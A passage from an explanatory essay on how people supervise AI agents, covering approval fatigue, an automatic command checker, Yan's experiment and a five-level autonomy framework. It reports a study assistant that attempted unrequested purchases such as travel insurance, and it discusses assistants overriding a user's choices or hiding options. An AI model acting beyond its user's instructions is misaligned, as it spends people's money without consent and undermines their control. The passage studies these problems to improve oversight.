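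This comes closest to measuring approval without reading, though the testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would with their own files. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. Some may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic used the results to argue for replacing most prompts with an automatic checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

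Yan's experiment is more relevant to personal assistants. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group judged every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and participants judged the other ten. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

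| | Judged every action | Model filtered the questions | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approved the insurance when asked | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Approved the lounge pass when asked | 32% | 39% | 61% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't say why, though having set rules may have made them feel protected. All three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a design protects people.

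Some of those who approved the insurance may have wanted it, and they weren't spending real money. If an assistant asks and the user agrees, it hasn't exceeded its authority. But the approval rate for the same $12 insurance ranged from 35% to 61%, which suggests people's answers depended partly on how the system was set up.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic thinks experienced users are switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere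 else* emphasised instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures. People who dislike an agent are also less likely to use it for 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start.

*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Of the 290 user reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved people who had turned on automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that gave too little information to judge. Programmers who turn approvals off can still watch the screen and step in, but Ana may be in a meeting while her assistant shops, so being able to interrupt it isn't much of a substitute for being asked.

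The better remedy is to ask fewer questions and make them worth answering. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. A plan gives people more to disagree with, but the difference also suggests they pay attention when they see a real choice. In Yan's experiment, cutting the questions from 18 to 10 barely reduced the share of unrequested actions that people blocked.

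Automatic checkers can help remove needless questions. But a checker that looks for dangerous commands can't detect whether Ana would rather fly direct, so the assistant should still ask her.

### A bag of coffee and a plane ticket

Suppose Ana's grocery order includes a particular $14 bag of coffee, and the shop's own brand costs $9. The same day, her assistant finds the $260 flight, which is non-refundable. For each order, the assistant could ask first, make the change and tell her afterwards, or announce the change and make it after a set time unless she cancels.

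| | Coffee, saving $5 | Non-refundable ticket, saving $160 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask first | The interruption may cost her a large part of the saving | She spends a few seconds and avoids a possible $260 loss |
| Act, then tell her | She drinks coffee she didn't choose or goes to the trouble of returning it | She finds out after the money has gone |
| Announce, then act unless she cancels | She can stop it if she sees the message before the shop packs the order | She loses $260 if she is asleep when the time runs out |

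Asking is clearly best for the ticket. If Ana's brand of coffee has sold out and she has left no instructions about substitutes, the assistant can buy the cheaper bag and tell her afterwards. But if her brand is in stock, the swap overrides her choice. Telling her limits the damage, but she still hasn't authorised the swap.

A grocery assistant could collect its money-saving suggestions and send them to the user once a week: "Four cheaper substitutes would save you $17. Do you want any of them?" The brands she chose should stay selected until she answers. Grouping the suggestions interrupts her once instead of four times, and the larger total saving makes the question more worthwhile. If she always accepts store-brand rice but never store-brand coffee, the assistant could offer to make that a rule.

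Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the assistant goes ahead unless the user has stopped it. This treats silence as agreement, so it matters what the assistant does when the countdown ends. If Ana has told her assistant to send an email, it could show her the text and wait two minutes before following her instruction. Such a delay would have addressed much of the students' complaint about the email to the professor. But if the assistant buys a flight she didn't ask for when the countdown ends, it overrides her instruction, and she may not even have seen the countdown. The assistant needs her agreement in advance to use a countdown this way, and she would be wise to give it only for things like groceries.

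A cancellation period can also let an assistant follow the user's instruction first and offer a cheaper option afterwards. US airlines generally let people cancel without charge within 24 hours of booking if they book with the airline itself at least a week before departure. For such a booking, the assistant could buy the direct flight immediately, as Ana asked, and tell her that she has until tomorrow to switch to the cheaper one. If she ignores the message, she still has the flight she wanted.

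Whatever the method, the message has to be specific. From "I bought the $9 coffee because yours had sold out. You can remove it until 6 p.m.", a user learns what changed, why, and how long she has to undo it. She learns almost nothing from "We've optimised your order."

### Five levels of autonomy

Providers need some way to set how much an assistant decides alone. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose five levels, each named after the user's role. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Applied to Ana's trip, the levels might look like this:

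| Level | Ana's role | How the trip gets booked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She searches and books, and the assistant compares fares when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | She chooses the flight while it looks for hotels, and she can take over its part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | It plans the trip and asks about her preferences, and she requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | It does the work and brings her the booking to approve |
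| 5 | Observer | It books the trip while she follows its progress |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this by giving the same model, with the same tools, the same research request at each level of autonomy. The model could draft a plan at every level, but at level 1 it leaves the planning to the user. So a provider can't justify giving its assistant more power just by pointing out that its latest model is better, because even a very capable assistant can ask before it buys.

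In this framework the developer picks the level, but the user of a personal assistant should be able to change it and to set it separately for different kinds of decision, since the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted far more control over an email than over a schedule. Ana might choose level 5 for groceries, level 4 for flights and level 1 for her husband's birthday present. Too many settings would bring back the fatigue they were meant to prevent, so the provider would need to set sensible defaults.

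None of the levels permits an override. They determine who decides what Ana has left open, so even a level 5 assistant must follow her instruction of "direct flights only". But a low level doesn't prevent overrides, since even a level 1 assistant could hide the direct flights from her.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves. A certificate would be more useful to someone choosing a personal assistant if it also stated what the assistant does when it disagrees with its user.
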